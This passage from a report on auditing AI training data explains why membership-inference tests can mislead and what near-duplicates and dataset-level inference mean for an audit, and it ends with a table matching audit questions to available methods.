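Some earlier results looked much better because of how researchers built the tests. A common design used old web pages as the training texts and pages written after the model's release as the outside texts. A program could separate the two by date or vocabulary without learning anything about the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that "blind" methods, which have no access to the model, can do far better on such tests than the published attacks. Their design compares data used to train a model before a saved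 checkpoint with data scheduled for use after it. Both sets come from the same mixture, so any difference in scores should be due to the training.

Shi and colleagues instead matched the two groups on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. They also discarded outside texts if 20% or more of their 13-token sequences occurred in the training data. A classifier that saw only the words then did no better than guessing at telling the groups apart. When they replaced the matched training texts with random ones, the AUC of individual methods moved by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down. An auditor who compares an author's published essays with recent news articles could therefore get convincing evidence that the essays were or were not in the training data, for reasons unrelated to training.

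More computing power doesn't solve the problem. A stronger attack uses it to train many reference models, some with the text and some without, and compares the target model with both groups. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained on their data only once, as large models typically are. The attack worked better on models trained on the same data repeatedly.

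Near-copies make it unclear what counts as being in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it, while a lightly edited training text may no longer match the original string. If the developer removed the author's page but kept the magazine's, a test of the model may well still detect the essay. The result would correctly show that the model was trained on the essay's words, but it would misleadingly suggest that the author's page had not been removed.

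Combining many texts from one source gives a stronger signal of whether they were used in training, so newer methods test a whole dataset, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025). A publisher with 10,000 articles may be able to show a small average difference that no single article reveals, but an author with only one essay can't use this approach. According to *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), such tests require texts known to be inside and outside the training data, plus a separate set for choosing the threshold. Unpublished drafts from the same years and writers would be a good comparison, if the publisher kept them.

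### Which test answers which question

Counts and replay show whether the record is sound, while the other tests use it, or do without it, to answer the questions an audit may ask:

| Audit question | If records exist | If records are missing | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on this item? | Search the final index, then check the log of the run | Search the corpus for exact and near copies; with only the model, use membership inference | Paraphrases, and almost any single text if the auditor has only the model |
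| Where did this item come from? | Trace it back to a capture and compare hashes | Match its text to a web archive | Which of several copies the developer used |
| On what terms did the developer obtain it? | Trace it back, then compare the recorded terms with an archived page from the same date | Look for an archived copy of each matching page | Terms on pages that nobody archived, and whether the site had the right to offer them |
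| Has the developer removed everything from a withdrawn source? | Trace every item from the source forward, then search for near-copies | Search the corpus for each withdrawn text | Rewritten and translated versions |
| Did the developer train on anything it has not disclosed? | Reconcile counts and look for items with no parent; a proof about the training run can add evidence | Test the model on suspected datasets | Any source that the auditor does not think to test |
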